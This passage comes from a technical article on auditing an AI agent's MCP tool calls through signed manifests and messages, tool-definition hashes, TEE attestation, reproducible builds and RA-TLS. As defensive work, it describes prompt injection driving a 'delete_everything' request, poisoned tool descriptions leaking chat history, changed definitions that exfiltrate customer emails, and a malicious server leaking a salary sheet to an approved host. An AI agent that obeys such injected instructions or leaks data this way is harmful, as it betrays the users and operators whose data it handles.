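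The auditor can avoid some of this dependence by fetching the ticket company's document directly and checking it against signers the auditor has chosen. However, the document has no issue date or expiry date, so a copy fetched in October doesn't show what the server published in August. Metere lists expiry and revocation of individual documents as future work. The document also contains no public key for the server itself, so the auditor cannot use it to check a reply.

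Few servers are likely to publish such a document now. Metere writes that public Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers don't publish one because there is no standard for it, and that the extension has not yet been submitted to MCP's maintainers, although the paper's acknowledgements cite a companion proposal to them. The charter of MCP's security group still lists server identity, attestation and admission as an area where requirements are being worked out.

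### Gmail, where Google signs nothing

The system began with a server of this kind, a Google-run MCP server that lets Enclawed's agent use Gmail. Google publishes no admission document, so Enclawed signs a manifest itself. The manifest belongs to a bridge, a small extension that registers Google's address at the "internal" level with a closed list of tools for reading and composing mail, such as `search_threads` and `create_draft`. If injected instructions make the agent request `delete_everything`, the gateway refuses the request before contacting Google.

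This is a sensible precaution, and it records a real decision, but that decision is entirely Enclawed's. The bridge can skip the check of the server's document, and the gateway then logs `mcp.connect.allow`, the same event it logs when a document passes. An auditor would be wrong to read that entry as a statement by Google. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to check the bridge's settings and find out whose key signed what.

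### The adversarial tests

Metere reports that all 48 tests of the system and its Google bridge pass, including 20 adversarial ones. The tests replace the network with stand-ins that count every attempt to send data. In one group, the gateway received 31 disguised tool names, including `list_labels; delete_everything` and names with look-alike Unicode letters. It refused them all and sent nothing. In another group, it accepted 2 valid documents and refused 12 invalid ones, each at the expected check. Metere made each invalid document by changing one thing in a valid one, so each test isolated a single check.

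A larger campaign used Llama 3.2, a language model running locally, to invent attacks in 1,500 rounds for each attack type. After removing duplicates, Metere had 27,025 tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the gateway refused every one. In a live test with Google's server, the gateway forwarded an allowed tool call and blocked one not on the list.

The large test counts add little evidence to the small ones. The gateway compares tool names exactly, so it rejects every name that isn't on the allowed list, however many the model invents. The model had no signing key, so a successful forgery would have required breaking the signature scheme or finding a bug in the code. The most informative result came from the adversarial tests, which exposed a weakness in an earlier version's origin binding and led to the present form of check 8. The vendor ran these tests on its own product, although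 anyone can rerun the 48. None of the reported tests covered the auditor's main worry, an approved server that misreported its results.

### Signed messages in MCPS

An auditor who wants to check a reply needs a key that belongs to the server. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes one in an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF. Each party gets a "passport" that ties a public key to a name and a web origin, and signs every message with the matching private key. The signature covers four items:

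*s* = Sign(*H*(message), nonce, passport identifier, time)

The receiver rejects a repeated nonce and, by default, a message more than five minutes old, with a minute's allowance for inaccurate clocks. If the ticket company signed "Ticket T-17 updated" in this way and kept its key secret, the retailer could not have invented the reply. The signed reply would be good evidence that the call reached the ticket company and that the reply came back unaltered.

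A signed reply may not give a later verifier enough evidence. It contains the request's number but no hash of the request, so if the reply were only "Done", the retailer could present it beside a different request with the same number. The time comes from the signer's own clock, so the ticket company could backdate a message. The passport may also have expired by the time of an audit. At the highest of the draft's five trust levels, the authority that issued the passport must publish signed revocation information, which can be a dated status for each passport. A retailer that expects an audit should save the passport's dated status with the reply.

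Anyone can set up an authority and issue passports, so the auditor has to choose which authorities to accept. The draft ranks self-signed server passports at level 0, which it treats as no verification.

Version 01 of the draft, dated 21 August 2026, remains active until 22 February 2027. It is intended for the standards track, but the IETF's page for the March version lists it as Sharif's individual submission with no stream, so that version did not have the IETF's endorsement. The August version still exchanges passports during the `initialize` handshake, which MCP had dropped about three weeks earlier, so as written it works only between programs that fall back to the older protocol. The signatures don't depend on the handshake, but a client on the new protocol would need another way to obtain the server's passport.

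### Signed tool definitions

A tool's definition is worth checking separately because the model reads the description and tends to follow it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reports that Invariant Labs showed how a "Fact of the Day" tool could leak a user's entire WhatsApp history through instructions hidden in its description.

In MCPS, a tool's author signs the tool's name, description, input schema and, optionally, the origin that should serve it. The client stores a hash of these fields the first time it sees the tool and compares the hash on later connections. If the hash has changed, the client can alert the user, reject the tool or accept the new definition. The draft recommends an alert at its middle trust levels and rejection at the top two.

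Sharif describes the signature as covering the full tool object, but MCP definitions can contain more than those four fields. A server could change an annotation from "may delete data" to "read-only" and the signature would still be valid. The signature doesn't cover the signing date either, so anyone who stores the definition can change the date. An old definition's signature also stays valid, so the client can detect that a server has gone back to that definition only by checking its stored hash. The hash doesn't show that anyone reviewed the definition, because the client may have stored the first one it received.

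Microsoft's draft gateway also stores hashes of each tool's description and schema, and raises a critical alert if either changes. The gateway signs messages with an HMAC, so they have the same drawback for outsiders as the NabaOS receipts.

Acharya and Gupta state the goal formally. For every call *i* to a tool *t*, the definition in force must equal the approved one:

def<sub>i</sub>(*t*) = def<sub>approved</sub>(*t*)

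A gateway can test this by comparing two hashes before each call. Their framework, MCPShield, has the server sign a record for each tool:

Sign(*H*(def(*t*)) ‖ version ‖ time ‖ dependencies)

The last item is a hash of the tool's dependency tree, meaning the other software it uses. Before each call, the gateway verifies the signature, compares the definition's hash with the approved one, checks that the version number has not gone down, and compares the dependencies with known good values. Unlike in MCPS, the signature covers the version and the date.

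The records also go into an attestation log, modelled on the public logs of web certificates. This could help an auditor more than the signatures do, because the retailer and the ticket company could not easily agree months later to misrepresent how `update_ticket` had been defined. An auditor could also check whether the server had published different definitions over time. But none of the four checks requires proof that a record is in the log, so a server could sign a special definition for one client and never publish it, unless the gateway also refused unlogged records. Acharya and Gupta estimate that the checks would take under two milliseconds per call, but they have not built or tested the framework.

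### When the definition changes after approval

Suppose the retailer reviewed `update_ticket` in June, when it took a ticket number and a status. In August the ticket company adds a `customer_email` argument and an instruction for the model to fill it in. The domain, its certificate and the OAuth token stay the same. The admission document still passes all eight checks, because it contains no tool definitions, and the name `update_ticket` is still on the allowed list. The agent starts sending customers' email addresses to a company that never received them before, and every call has the retailer's recorded approval.

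Metere acknowledges this gap and leaves it to a separate monitor, which would record each tool's definition when the tool first appears after admission and then watch for changes. A baseline recorded then has the same weakness as the stored hash in MCPS. A better baseline would be the definition that the retailer's reviewers read, stored with the date and the reviewer's name.

To audit T-17, the auditor should compare that reviewed definition with the one the agent's client had when the model wrote the call. The server's current copy may have changed since then, so the retailer needs to have saved the definition, or its hash, at the time. If the hashes differ, the auditor should read both versions before drawing conclusions, since the change may be a corrected spelling mistake or a new release that had reached only some copies of the server. The Model Context Protocol project has yet to decide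 how to treat these cases, and its security group's charter leaves open whether a change after approval is ordinary versioning, a reason for renewed approval or a security event.

A verifier may also want to find out what the gateway did after it detected a change. Microsoft's draft requires the gateway to update the version in its stored fingerprint when it raises the alert. If an implementation also replaces the stored hashes at that point, the next check will pass, and the only trace of the change will be one alert in an old log.

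### When the definition stays the same and the code changes

The ticket company could also leave the definition alone and change the program behind it. Acharya and Gupta list this as an unsolved problem and suggest that solving it would probably require reproducible builds, formal specifications of what tools do, and monitoring of their behaviour. The dependency hash in their signed record doesn't solve it, because the server supplies that hash and nothing shows that the running program uses those dependencies. Sharif also says that a signature establishes who wrote a tool but not whether it is safe to run.

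The word "attested" can hide this limit. In Attested Tool-Server Admission, and in the "tool attestation records" of Acharya and Gupta, it means that an approved key signed a statement, not that a processor measured any code. The version number "2.3.1" in the ticket server's document is text that a signer typed, and the signer may be the ticket company itself. A reader who sees the term "attested server" should ask which key signed the statement and whether hardware measured the server.

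Signed replies can remove most of the doubt about whether the call reached the ticket company and the result came back unaltered. But the earlier illustrative ceiling of 0.70 on the whole claim still applies until the auditor has evidence about the code.

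## Check servers that run on the operator's own machines

Suppose the retailer stops using the ticket company's hosted service. Instead, it downloads release 2.3.1 of the company's server and runs it on its own machines, either as a subprocess of the support application or in its own cloud account. A subprocess has no domain or TLS certificate, so the earlier checks on where a call went can't be applied to it.

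The auditor might now receive a log signed by the agent program, a record signed by the gateway and a reply signed by the ticket server. If all three programs keep their keys in ordinary software, the retailer can use all three keys. The three signatures are then no stronger evidence than a single statement from the retailer. Agreement between the records adds nothing, because the retailer can falsify all three to match.

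More careful logging doesn't solve this. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a wrapper around each local MCP server that records every request and response in a log that the agent cannot write to. The log exposes an agent that sends "region=Ashburn" to the tool and then reports a search in Montreal. But the retailer installs the wrapper and can edit the log.

The auditor has three ways to avoid relying only on the retailer's word. The strongest is to run the agent and the server inside one measured TEE image. The second strongest is to run the server in its own TEE, which the gateway checks before it forwards a call. The weakest is to rerun a signed release on the logged inputs, but this needs no special hardware, so it will often be the only option available.

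### Agent and server in one measured image

If the agent, the gateway and the ticket server all start from one image inside a TEE, one measurement covers them all, and the calls between them never leave protected memory. The retailer can still switch the machine off or feed it false data, but it cannot change a call or reply in transit.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this arrangement for safety tests of AI models. A model's developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and a tester doesn't want to hand over the questions, since the developer could prepare the model for them. Their protocol puts both into a TEE:

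1. The TEE starts from a public image, generates a key pair and attests to both.
2. The developer and the tester each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model so that only this TEE can read it, and the tester does the same with the test code and dataset.
3. The TEE decrypts both and runs the test code against the model in a sandbox, which keeps either from tampering with the rest of the machine.
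4. The TEE publishes the overall score *R*, along with an attestation that goes into a transparency log:

(*H*(model), *H*(test code and data)) → *R*

Later, another TEE can serve the model to users. It loads the model only if its hash matches the logged one, and it returns each answer with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

Step 4 needs care in implementation. Schnabl and colleagues say the attestation binds the score to the two hashes, but their pseudocode passes only the hashes to the signing function. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would publish an unsigned score.

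The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an AWS Nitro Enclave on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. At that speed, a 200-token tool call would take almost two minutes. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the gap between ordinary processors and the GPU, so it leaves out the added cost of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with TEE support to bring the overhead down to perhaps 5 times, but they haven't built one.

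Memory limits also forced them to compress the model to 4-bit precision. It answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once. A preparatory protocol lets the developer prove that the compressed model came from the original, but the score still applies only to the compressed model. Everyone also has to trust Amazon, which both runs the machines and signs the attestations. The parties could repeat the test on other makers' hardware, but the secrets could then leak from there too.

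### What changes when the agent needs tools

The three benchmarks consist of prompts and answers, so everything the test needs is in the TEE before it starts. A support agent needs a ticket server and some tickets as well. For an evaluation, the retailer can keep the system closed by adding the server to the image and loading a test database as another hashed input. The attestation would then have to cover more:

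(*H*(model), *H*(agent program), *H*(server), *H*(database before)) → (*H*(transcript), *H*(database after))

The final hash is especially useful because it lets an auditor who has a copy of the resulting database look up the status of T-17 directly instead of relying on the reply "Ticket T-17 updated". A live service is harder to check this way, partly because Nitro Enclaves have no persistent storage, so the real tickets have to be kept somewhere else.

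The system is no longer closed once a tool fetches something from outside. If the agent searches the web, the attestation can show which bytes reached the TEE, but it can't show that they were true or even that they came from the search engine.

Sharing an image also creates a risk that the benchmarks avoided. Many agents can run shell commands, and an agent inside the TEE could use them to alter the ticket server after the hardware has measured it. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in software builds, which also run untrusted code inside a TEE. Since current TEEs cannot contain other TEEs, it runs the untrusted code in a sandbox and keeps the program that records the evidence outside it. An agent needs to be sandboxed in the same way, because otherwise one shared image can be less secure than two separate ones.

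### A separate TEE for the server

If the ticket server runs in its own TEE, the agent can't access the server's memory. Before forwarding a call, the gateway checks the server's attestation and logs the result. The gateway needs to run in a TEE too, or the retailer could make it skip the check. The gateway must also confirm that it is connected to the attested machine, which remote servers have to prove in the same way. cMCP does not yet attest tool servers, so a retailer that wants this today has to build it.

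The retailer can still choose the reference value. If it changes two lines of the ticket server and adds the altered program's measurement to the gateway's list, every check passes. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) addresses a similar problem for relays that pass requests to hosted models. In its design, the relay's operator must publish each signed measurement in a public transparency log. The client accepts a measurement only after confirming that the entry is in the log and that nobody has rewritten the log since the client last checked it. In tests, the client refused measurements that were missing from the log or differed from the logged entry, as well as logs that had forked or gone back to an earlier state.

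A gateway could apply the same rule to tool servers. The retailer could still publish the measurement of a dishonest server, but it could not show one measurement to the gateway and another to the auditor. The auditor could also ask for the source code behind each entry, but somebody would then have to read it. The code for a ticket server and its database will be far longer than the 851 lines in the relay's trusted part.

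### Run the release again

Without a TEE, the auditor can test the retailer's account by repeating calls. Software publishers commonly sign each release, meaning one exact version of the package. The auditor gets release 2.3.1 from the ticket company, checks the signature, sends the program the requests in the retailer's log and compares the replies. The auditor does not need to run the agent again, which would be harder because a language model may make different calls the second time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of saved replies is not enough for repeating whole agent runs, since the agent may make a request that has no saved reply.

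Even an honest tool can give different results between runs if it reads the clock or draws random numbers. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) compared repeated runs of an honest tool that did both, and got a false alarm in all 20 trials. When every run received the same frozen clock and random seed, there were no false alarms in 20 trials. For an audit, the retailer has to log the time and seed when the original call happens, because nobody can recover them afterwards.

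| Tool | What the auditor needs in order to repeat a call | What a matching reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction from a PDF | The release and the file | Whether the agent really sent that file |
| Search in the ticket database | The same, with a snapshot of the database from that moment | Whether the snapshot is genuine |
| `update_ticket` | A snapshot that the test is allowed to change | Whether the original call changed the real database |
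| Web search or live prices | The auditor can only read the saved reply | Whether the reply was genuine |

Repetition works well for the first kind of tool. If the release turns a given file into a given text, it hardly matters whether the retailer used that release or another program that gives the same text. Repetition works badly for tools that act on the world. The auditor can't repeat a refund without paying the customer twice, and a test on a copy gives no evidence about the original payment. The auditor also has to restore the snapshot before each attempt, or T-17 will already be closed on the second run.

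A retailer that invents a request can run the real server on it and log a perfectly reproducible reply. Repetition therefore tests whether the replies fit the requests, not whether the requests ever happened. It works best if the retailer gives an outsider a hash of each day's log before it knows which calls the auditor will choose. If a fraction *f* of the replies is false and the auditor repeats *n* calls at random, the chance of missing every false one is at most

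(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 2% of replies are false, repeating 150 randomly chosen calls leaves less than a 5% chance of missing every false reply. If only one of 1,000 replies is false, the same sample would miss it 85% of the time, so the auditor should also repeat the calls that matter most.

### Trace a measurement back to source code

Both TEE arrangements produce a measurement, and a reproducible build is the most direct way to connect that measurement to code a person can read. *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026) describes work at Meta on a kernel that outsiders could rebuild this way.

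Few projects get that far. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 TEE deployments and found that only 27 offered both source code and a reference measurement. The team reproduced the measurement for seven of those using public documentation, and for another three using unpublished information from the developers. For the other 91% of deployments, an outsider cannot confirm that the attested program came from published source code. Most of the sample used Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects single processes, so the figure may overstate the problem for newer systems. Among the non-academic projects, the team could reproduce the measurement for 4 of 14 on AMD's SEV-SNP and none of the three on Intel's TDX.

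Many builds failed to match for mundane reasons. The measurement of one Microsoft framework depended on the directory in which Microsoft had built it. Some versions of the MongoDB database and the Nginx web server generated a new certificate during every build, and since the measurement covers the certificate, no two builds matched. Projects that used tools designed to pin every dependency did best, with matching builds for three out of seven. An auditor should ask the retailer for a trial rebuild before the evaluation starts, while the people who know the build directory are still available.

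Build provenance, a record of the source version, dependencies and tools that went into a program, is a weaker but more common kind of evidence. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, gives it a standard format. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) points out that ordinary provenance is only a claim, because anyone with a signing key can write a document that names clean source code. If the retailer's own build server signs the document, the auditor is again relying on the retailer's word.

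Attestable builds move the build itself into a TEE. In the design by Hugenroth and colleagues, the TEE downloads the source and stores its hash before any of the project's build instructions run. The build then takes place in a sandbox, and the hardware signs three values:

(measurement of the build image, *H*(source), *H*(finished program))

The auditor checks a signature and compares hashes, without compiling anything. The team built five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible, along with the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and four smaller programs. All eleven builds took 1 hour 34 minutes in a TEE, 14% longer than the 1 hour 22 minutes they took outside one. A stricter sandbox raised the increase to 62%. Starting the TEE added about 42 seconds to each build. These delays are small for software that a company releases every few weeks.

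The auditor still needs to know that the build image is trustworthy, and Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first such image with a reproducible build. Arko and Asad, whose company develops Kettle, do this, so anyone can rebuild Kettle's virtual machine from public source and compute its measurement. Kettle also puts a hash of the SLSA document into the hardware report, so existing tools can read the provenance and the report authenticates it. Relying on the hardware report requires more trust in the chip maker than an ordinary rebuild does. Running the same reproducible build on several TEEs from different makers reduces that dependence, because the result is sound if at least one of the TEEs is.

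The retailer may have modified the ticket server and may not want to publish its changes. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate work from *Attestable Audits*, adapts attestable builds to this case. The source and the finished program stay private, and the verifier sees only their hashes and a hardware attestation that the program was built from the source. This helps only if someone the auditor trusts has read the source with that hash. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores a mathematical proof that a specific compiler produced the program from the source, which would remove the need to repeat the build.

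### Why a signed release can still leak data

None of these methods shows that the code is harmless. A publisher's signature covers a hidden routine along with the rest of the program. In 2024, an official release of XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, contained a backdoor. Aun and colleagues studied what a hidden routine could do in a local MCP server.

The main example is a tool that reads text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. The agent's host usually starts a local server once and leaves it running for the whole session, so one process handles the data from every call. In the first call, the agent gives the tool a confidential salary sheet, and the hidden routine keeps a copy in memory. In the third call, the agent gives the tool an invoice, which the outside service is allowed to receive, and the routine adds the salary sheet to the tool's request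 to the service. The signature is valid, the destination is on the approved list, and the agent gets the correct text of the invoice.

The team tried this against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that controls which files a tool can open and which hosts it can contact. Its stronger settings blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host in every trial. The salary data still got out in every trial under all seven settings, because it went to a permitted host. One of those settings reapplied the policy for each call but left the process and its memory in place.

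An auditor who repeats calls could miss this too. If the auditor runs the third call alone in a fresh process, there is no salary sheet to leak, and the reply matches the log. To find the leak, the auditor has to run the session's calls in order in one process and compare what the tool sends out, not just what it returns to the agent. A release can also behave normally until it receives a particular document. Aun and colleagues wrote 52 malicious releases. A code scan flagged only one after they disguised the code, and a three-call test with decoy data flagged 28.

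Their proposed defence, germline execution, assumes that the code may be malicious and limits what it can see. The host starts the tool once in a clean process, the germline, which never receives user data. For each call, a trusted program called the broker does the following:

1. It groups the places that will receive data according to what each may see. The outside service may see the invoice, and the agent may see both the invoice and the salary sheet.
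2. It makes a separate copy of the germline for each group and gives each copy only the data that its group may see.
3. It delivers a request to the outside service only from the copy that belongs to that service.
4. It destroys the copies after the call. A tool that needs to remember something has to store it through the broker, which keeps separate storage for each level of access.

The intended result is that the requests to a destination *d* depend only on things *d* may know:

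requests(*d*) = *F*(public details of the call, data *d* may see, stored state *d* may see, clock and seed, permitted replies)

Aun and colleagues prove that this holds for any signed release, provided that the copies cannot communicate by other routes and that the broker, the operating system's kernel and the labels on the data are correct. The proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. They also ran 51 attack cases three times under each of six arrangements:

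| Arrangement | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Valid signature only | 114 (74.5%) |
| Sensitivity labels on the tool's replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| Labels, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a fresh process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| One germline copy per call, holding all the data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

Clearing the memory between calls accounts for much of the improvement. Some leaks remain, including those from calls that hold public and private data together, so the full design splits those calls. The team wrote the attacks itself, so the result of zero leaks is weak evidence about attacks it didn't think of, and the proof is a better reason for confidence. A local language model generated another 91 working attacks. Germline execution stopped all 91, while a list of permitted destinations would have stopped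 71.

Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than starting a fresh process. Four existing MCP servers gave the same output as before in 780 calls, apart from the time of day reported by a clock tool. Their median response times rose from 1.2–18.4 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds. Few people would notice this delay next to the time a language model takes to write a call.

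Germline execution protects the retailer from the ticket company, but the retailer controls the broker and the kernel, so an auditor can learn little about the retailer from it unless the broker runs inside a measured image. Outsiders can still check some of the evidence. When two copies send different requests to the same destination, the broker can save a record of about 7 kilobytes, and anyone with the release and the data involved can rerun the comparison. If the tool is deterministic under the frozen clock and seed, a confirmed difference proves that this release lets private data affect what it sends out, but not that a leak happened on a particular day.

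The defence also limits only where data goes, so a tool could still send an unwanted command to delete a ticket if the command contained no private data. It works only for programs that the retailer can copy. For a server on someone else's machine, the broker has to assume that any reply may contain everything the server was ever allowed to see. In one test, this assumption stopped a leak from a remote tool, but with an honest remote tool it blocked three public posts, while ordinary labels blocked one.

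## Check remote servers that can attest to their own code

Suppose the retailer returns to the ticket company's hosted service, which now runs in a TEE and lets clients check the server's code. The retailer cannot alter this server, and the ticket company cannot change the program without changing its measurement. The auditor can now get evidence about the weakest link, the server's code, if that evidence comes from the machine that handled the call.

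RA-TLS, or remotely attested TLS, meets that condition by tying the attestation to the encrypted connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), an early Intel paper that many later designs follow, describes putting the attestation inside the server's certificate so that TLS software needs only small changes.

### RA-TLS with an MCP server

Metorial's *attestable-mcp-server*, a catalogue page, describes an open-source example by a developer called CoBrowser. It is an MCP server that runs in Intel's SGX with the help of Gramine, a toolkit for running programs in TEEs. Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning* explains the certificate in detail. If the ticket company used this design, a call would go as follows:

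1. The server starts in the TEE and generates a key pair. The private key stays in protected memory.
2. The server puts a hash of the public key into a short list of claims, and gives the hardware a hash of that list.
3. The hardware returns a quote, Intel's term for signed attestation evidence. It contains the measurement and the hash of the claims.
4. The server puts the public key, the claims and the quote into a TLS certificate, which it signs itself.
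5. The gateway connects. During the TLS handshake, the server presents the certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
6. The gateway checks the quote against Intel's certificates, recomputes both hashes, and compares the measurement with a reference value.
7. If everything matches, the gateway sends the `update_ticket` call over the same connection.

The quote therefore has the form

Sign<sub>hardware</sub>(*M*, *H*(claims)), where the claims include *H*(public key)

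and *M* is the measurement. If the measured program never exports its private key, nothing else can be at the other end of the connection.

The gateway's settings determine how much step 6 checks. Gramine's verification library compares four values: a hash of the exact code, a hash of the key that signed the code, a product number and a minimum security version. If an operator sets one of these to `any`, the library skips that comparison. With all four set to `any`, the gateway would accept every genuine SGX program. The library rejects debug mode and outdated firmware by default, but other settings can allow them. An auditor should ask for the settings as well as the result.

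CoBrowser's project supplies only the server's half. Its to-do list still includes a client that demonstrates RA-TLS and a published set of signed measurements. For now, the retailer would have to write steps 5 to 7 itself and build the server to obtain a reference value. According to the project, the build works even without SGX hardware. Each builder signs with a new key, so the retailer should compare the code hash, not the signer's hash.

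*The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* (2026) explains that the certificate is self-signed because most certificate authorities won't sign one with this kind of content. The quote therefore identifies the code but not who runs it. Anyone could rent an SGX machine, run the public ticket server with an empty database, and pass all seven steps. To rule that out, the gateway needs the ticket company's endorsement of the key, such as an ordinary web certificate for the same key. Checking the domain name alone isn't enough, because one domain can have several certificates and the quote covers only one key.

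### Why the quote has to cover the connection

A quote that covers only the gateway's nonce proves that a genuine machine somewhere is running the right code. The ticket company could keep one such machine and send its customers to an altered server on ordinary hardware. When the gateway sends a nonce, the altered server forwards it to the genuine machine and passes back the valid quote. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes the same relay attack in the attestation of client programs.

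The altered server can also read the customers' data while forwarding the calls, so that every reply is still correct. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay. The altered server could also drop the call for T-17 and write "Ticket T-17 updated" itself.

| What the quote covers | What an attacker still needs |
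|---|---|
| Only the gateway's nonce | Access to any genuine server with the approved code |
| The server's public key | The private key from inside the TEE |
| A value unique to the current connection | The connection's secrets, or control of an approved TEE |

RA-TLS certificates belong in the second row. This protection fails if someone supplies the private key from outside or a bug leaks it, as Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) point out in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*. An auditor with the source code can check that the server generates its own key and has no function for exporting it.

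Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, want developers to abandon attestation during the handshake. They formally analysed seven ways of tying evidence to a connection at that stage and found relay attacks on all of them. Several vendors acknowledged the flaw (CVE-2026-33697, severity 7.5 out of 10), and in September one of them, Privasys, moved two of its products to attestation after the handshake. The finding is serious, but the title overstates it for designs whose evidence covers the server's public key, because the attacker still needs the private key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) arrives at much the same condition.

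Certificates like CoBrowser's normally contain a quote generated before the handshake, so they can't include the gateway's nonce. If the private key leaks, an attacker can reuse the old certificate. Its validity dates give little protection, because Gramine's defaults run from January 2001 to the end of 2030.

Newer designs produce the quote after the handshake and include in it an exporter, a value that both ends compute from the connection's secrets. A quote has 64 bytes for such data. *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* suggests using half for the hash of the public key and half for the exporter, so that clients that can't compute the exporter can still check the key. As of March 2026, the slides by Sardar and colleagues listed no known attacks on attestation after the handshake.

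TLSLatch, built by Gu and colleagues, gets a similar result without changes to the application or its TLS library. At the start of each connection, the server sends a temporary public value (a key share). A program in the TEE hashes that value and obtains evidence that covers the hash. A program on the client's machine holds back outgoing data until the evidence passes verification. The prototype, running on Hygon's confidential virtual machines, completed 1-kilobyte requests in 57% to 66% less time than a setup that wraps one TLS connection in another. TLSLatch checks the evidence once per connection, and later requests on that connection rely on that check.

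### Load balancers that end TLS

Many web services decrypt traffic at a load balancer, which forwards it to the servers behind it. If the ticket company does this outside the TEE, the gateway receives the load balancer's ordinary certificate, and the load balancer can read and change every call and reply. A valid quote from the server behind it doesn't prevent this, because the gateway's encrypted connection ends at the load balancer.

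The simplest remedy is TLS passthrough, in which the load balancer forwards the encrypted bytes without decrypting them. The July MCP release conveniently puts the method and the tool's name in headers, but a load balancer that can't decrypt a request can't read them. It can still spread connections over identical copies of the server. Each copy normally has its own key and quote, so the gateway has to repeat the check whenever it opens a new connection.

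If the ticket company wants to keep decrypting at the load balancer, the gateway can encrypt the call a second time with a key that only the TEE can use. Alibaba's confidential inference service works this way, according to Gu and colleagues. The quote then has to cover the inner key. Both sides need extra software, and every message has to be encrypted twice. The ticket company could also move the program that decrypts traffic into the TEE, where the measurement can cover it too.

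With any of these remedies, equipment outside the TEE can still delay or drop calls, choose which copy answers, and see the timing and size of messages. To find out whether the remedy was in use, the auditor should check that the quote covers the key protecting the call.

### Frequent updates

If the ticket company releases a new version every week, a gateway that expects one exact measurement will reject the server after each release. Signal, the messaging app, has this problem with a service that finds which of a user's contacts have accounts. The service has over 40 million users. Each user's app contains the rules for checking the service's attestation, so any change to the server's code or platform requires an update to the apps (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2025, *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*).

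The gateway can avoid this by accepting any program from a particular signer that meets a minimum version. In Gramine, the retailer would specify the signer's hash and the security version and set the code hash to `any`. New releases would pass, and raising the minimum would block old releases with known flaws. But if the ticket company holds the signing key, it can sign server code that reports success without writing anything. The hardware would then prove only that the ticket company had approved the program running on its own server.

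An independent laboratory would be a better signer if it reviewed each release before signing. But it would have to keep up with weekly releases, and an urgent security fix would have to wait for the review or go live without one.

For an audit after the event, the best compromise may be for the gateway to accept only measurements listed in a transparency log, as it could for the retailer's own servers. The auditor can then ask for a review of only the releases that handled the calls in question, perhaps two or three out of fifty.

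### Servers with private source code

If the ticket company keeps its source code private, a matching hash shows only that the same unknown program ran each time. This still rules out a special version for one customer, and it lets the auditor test a separate copy with the same measurement and apply the findings to the live server. But tests can miss code that runs only on a particular input, and the two copies may differ in databases and settings that the measurement doesn't cover.

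A reviewer can read the code under a confidentiality agreement, build it, and sign a statement such as "measurement `9f3c…` belongs to a server that writes the change before it reports success". If the reviewer can't do the build, an attestable build can show that the program came from the source the reviewer read. Either way, the auditor has to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, even though the ticket company usually pays for the review. Each new release needs another review, at least of the changes.

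A language model inside a TEE could also read the code without showing it to any person. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the property this relies on, which is that a TEE can conceal a program and its inputs and release only chosen outputs. Combining that with an attestable build, the TEE could load a public model, a public list of questions and the private source, then build the server and sign:

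(*H*(model), *H*(questions), *H*(source)) → (the model's findings, *M*)

The auditor could confirm that a known model had examined the source behind measurement *M*, but would still have to trust the model's judgement. The source might contain comments written to mislead the model. The ticket company could also revise a dishonest program until the model approved it, so the TEE should publish every attempt, including the failures. The code scan in Aun and colleagues' tests missed nearly every disguised release. A current model might do better, but someone should test it on planted flaws before the auditor relies on its approval.

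### Several chip makers and clouds

The retailer's agent may use one server on Intel hardware, another on AMD hardware, and a third in a cloud that wraps the chip's evidence in its own format. The verifier then needs separate software for each. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad et al., 2026) reports 11 such components in Trustee, an open-source verifier. A flaw in any one could compromise the results for all the others.

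With TrustMee, the evidence comes with a reference to a small program, the checker, that can check it. The verifier fetches the checker and runs it in a WebAssembly sandbox, which restricts what it can access. A dishonest server could supply a checker that approves everything, so the verifier hashes the checker and adds the hash, along with the signer's key if there is one, to the result. The verifier's policy can then accept, for instance, only checkers signed by AMD for AMD evidence. The verifier must choose the policy without relying on the checker's output, because a false checker could report that it is checking some other hardware.

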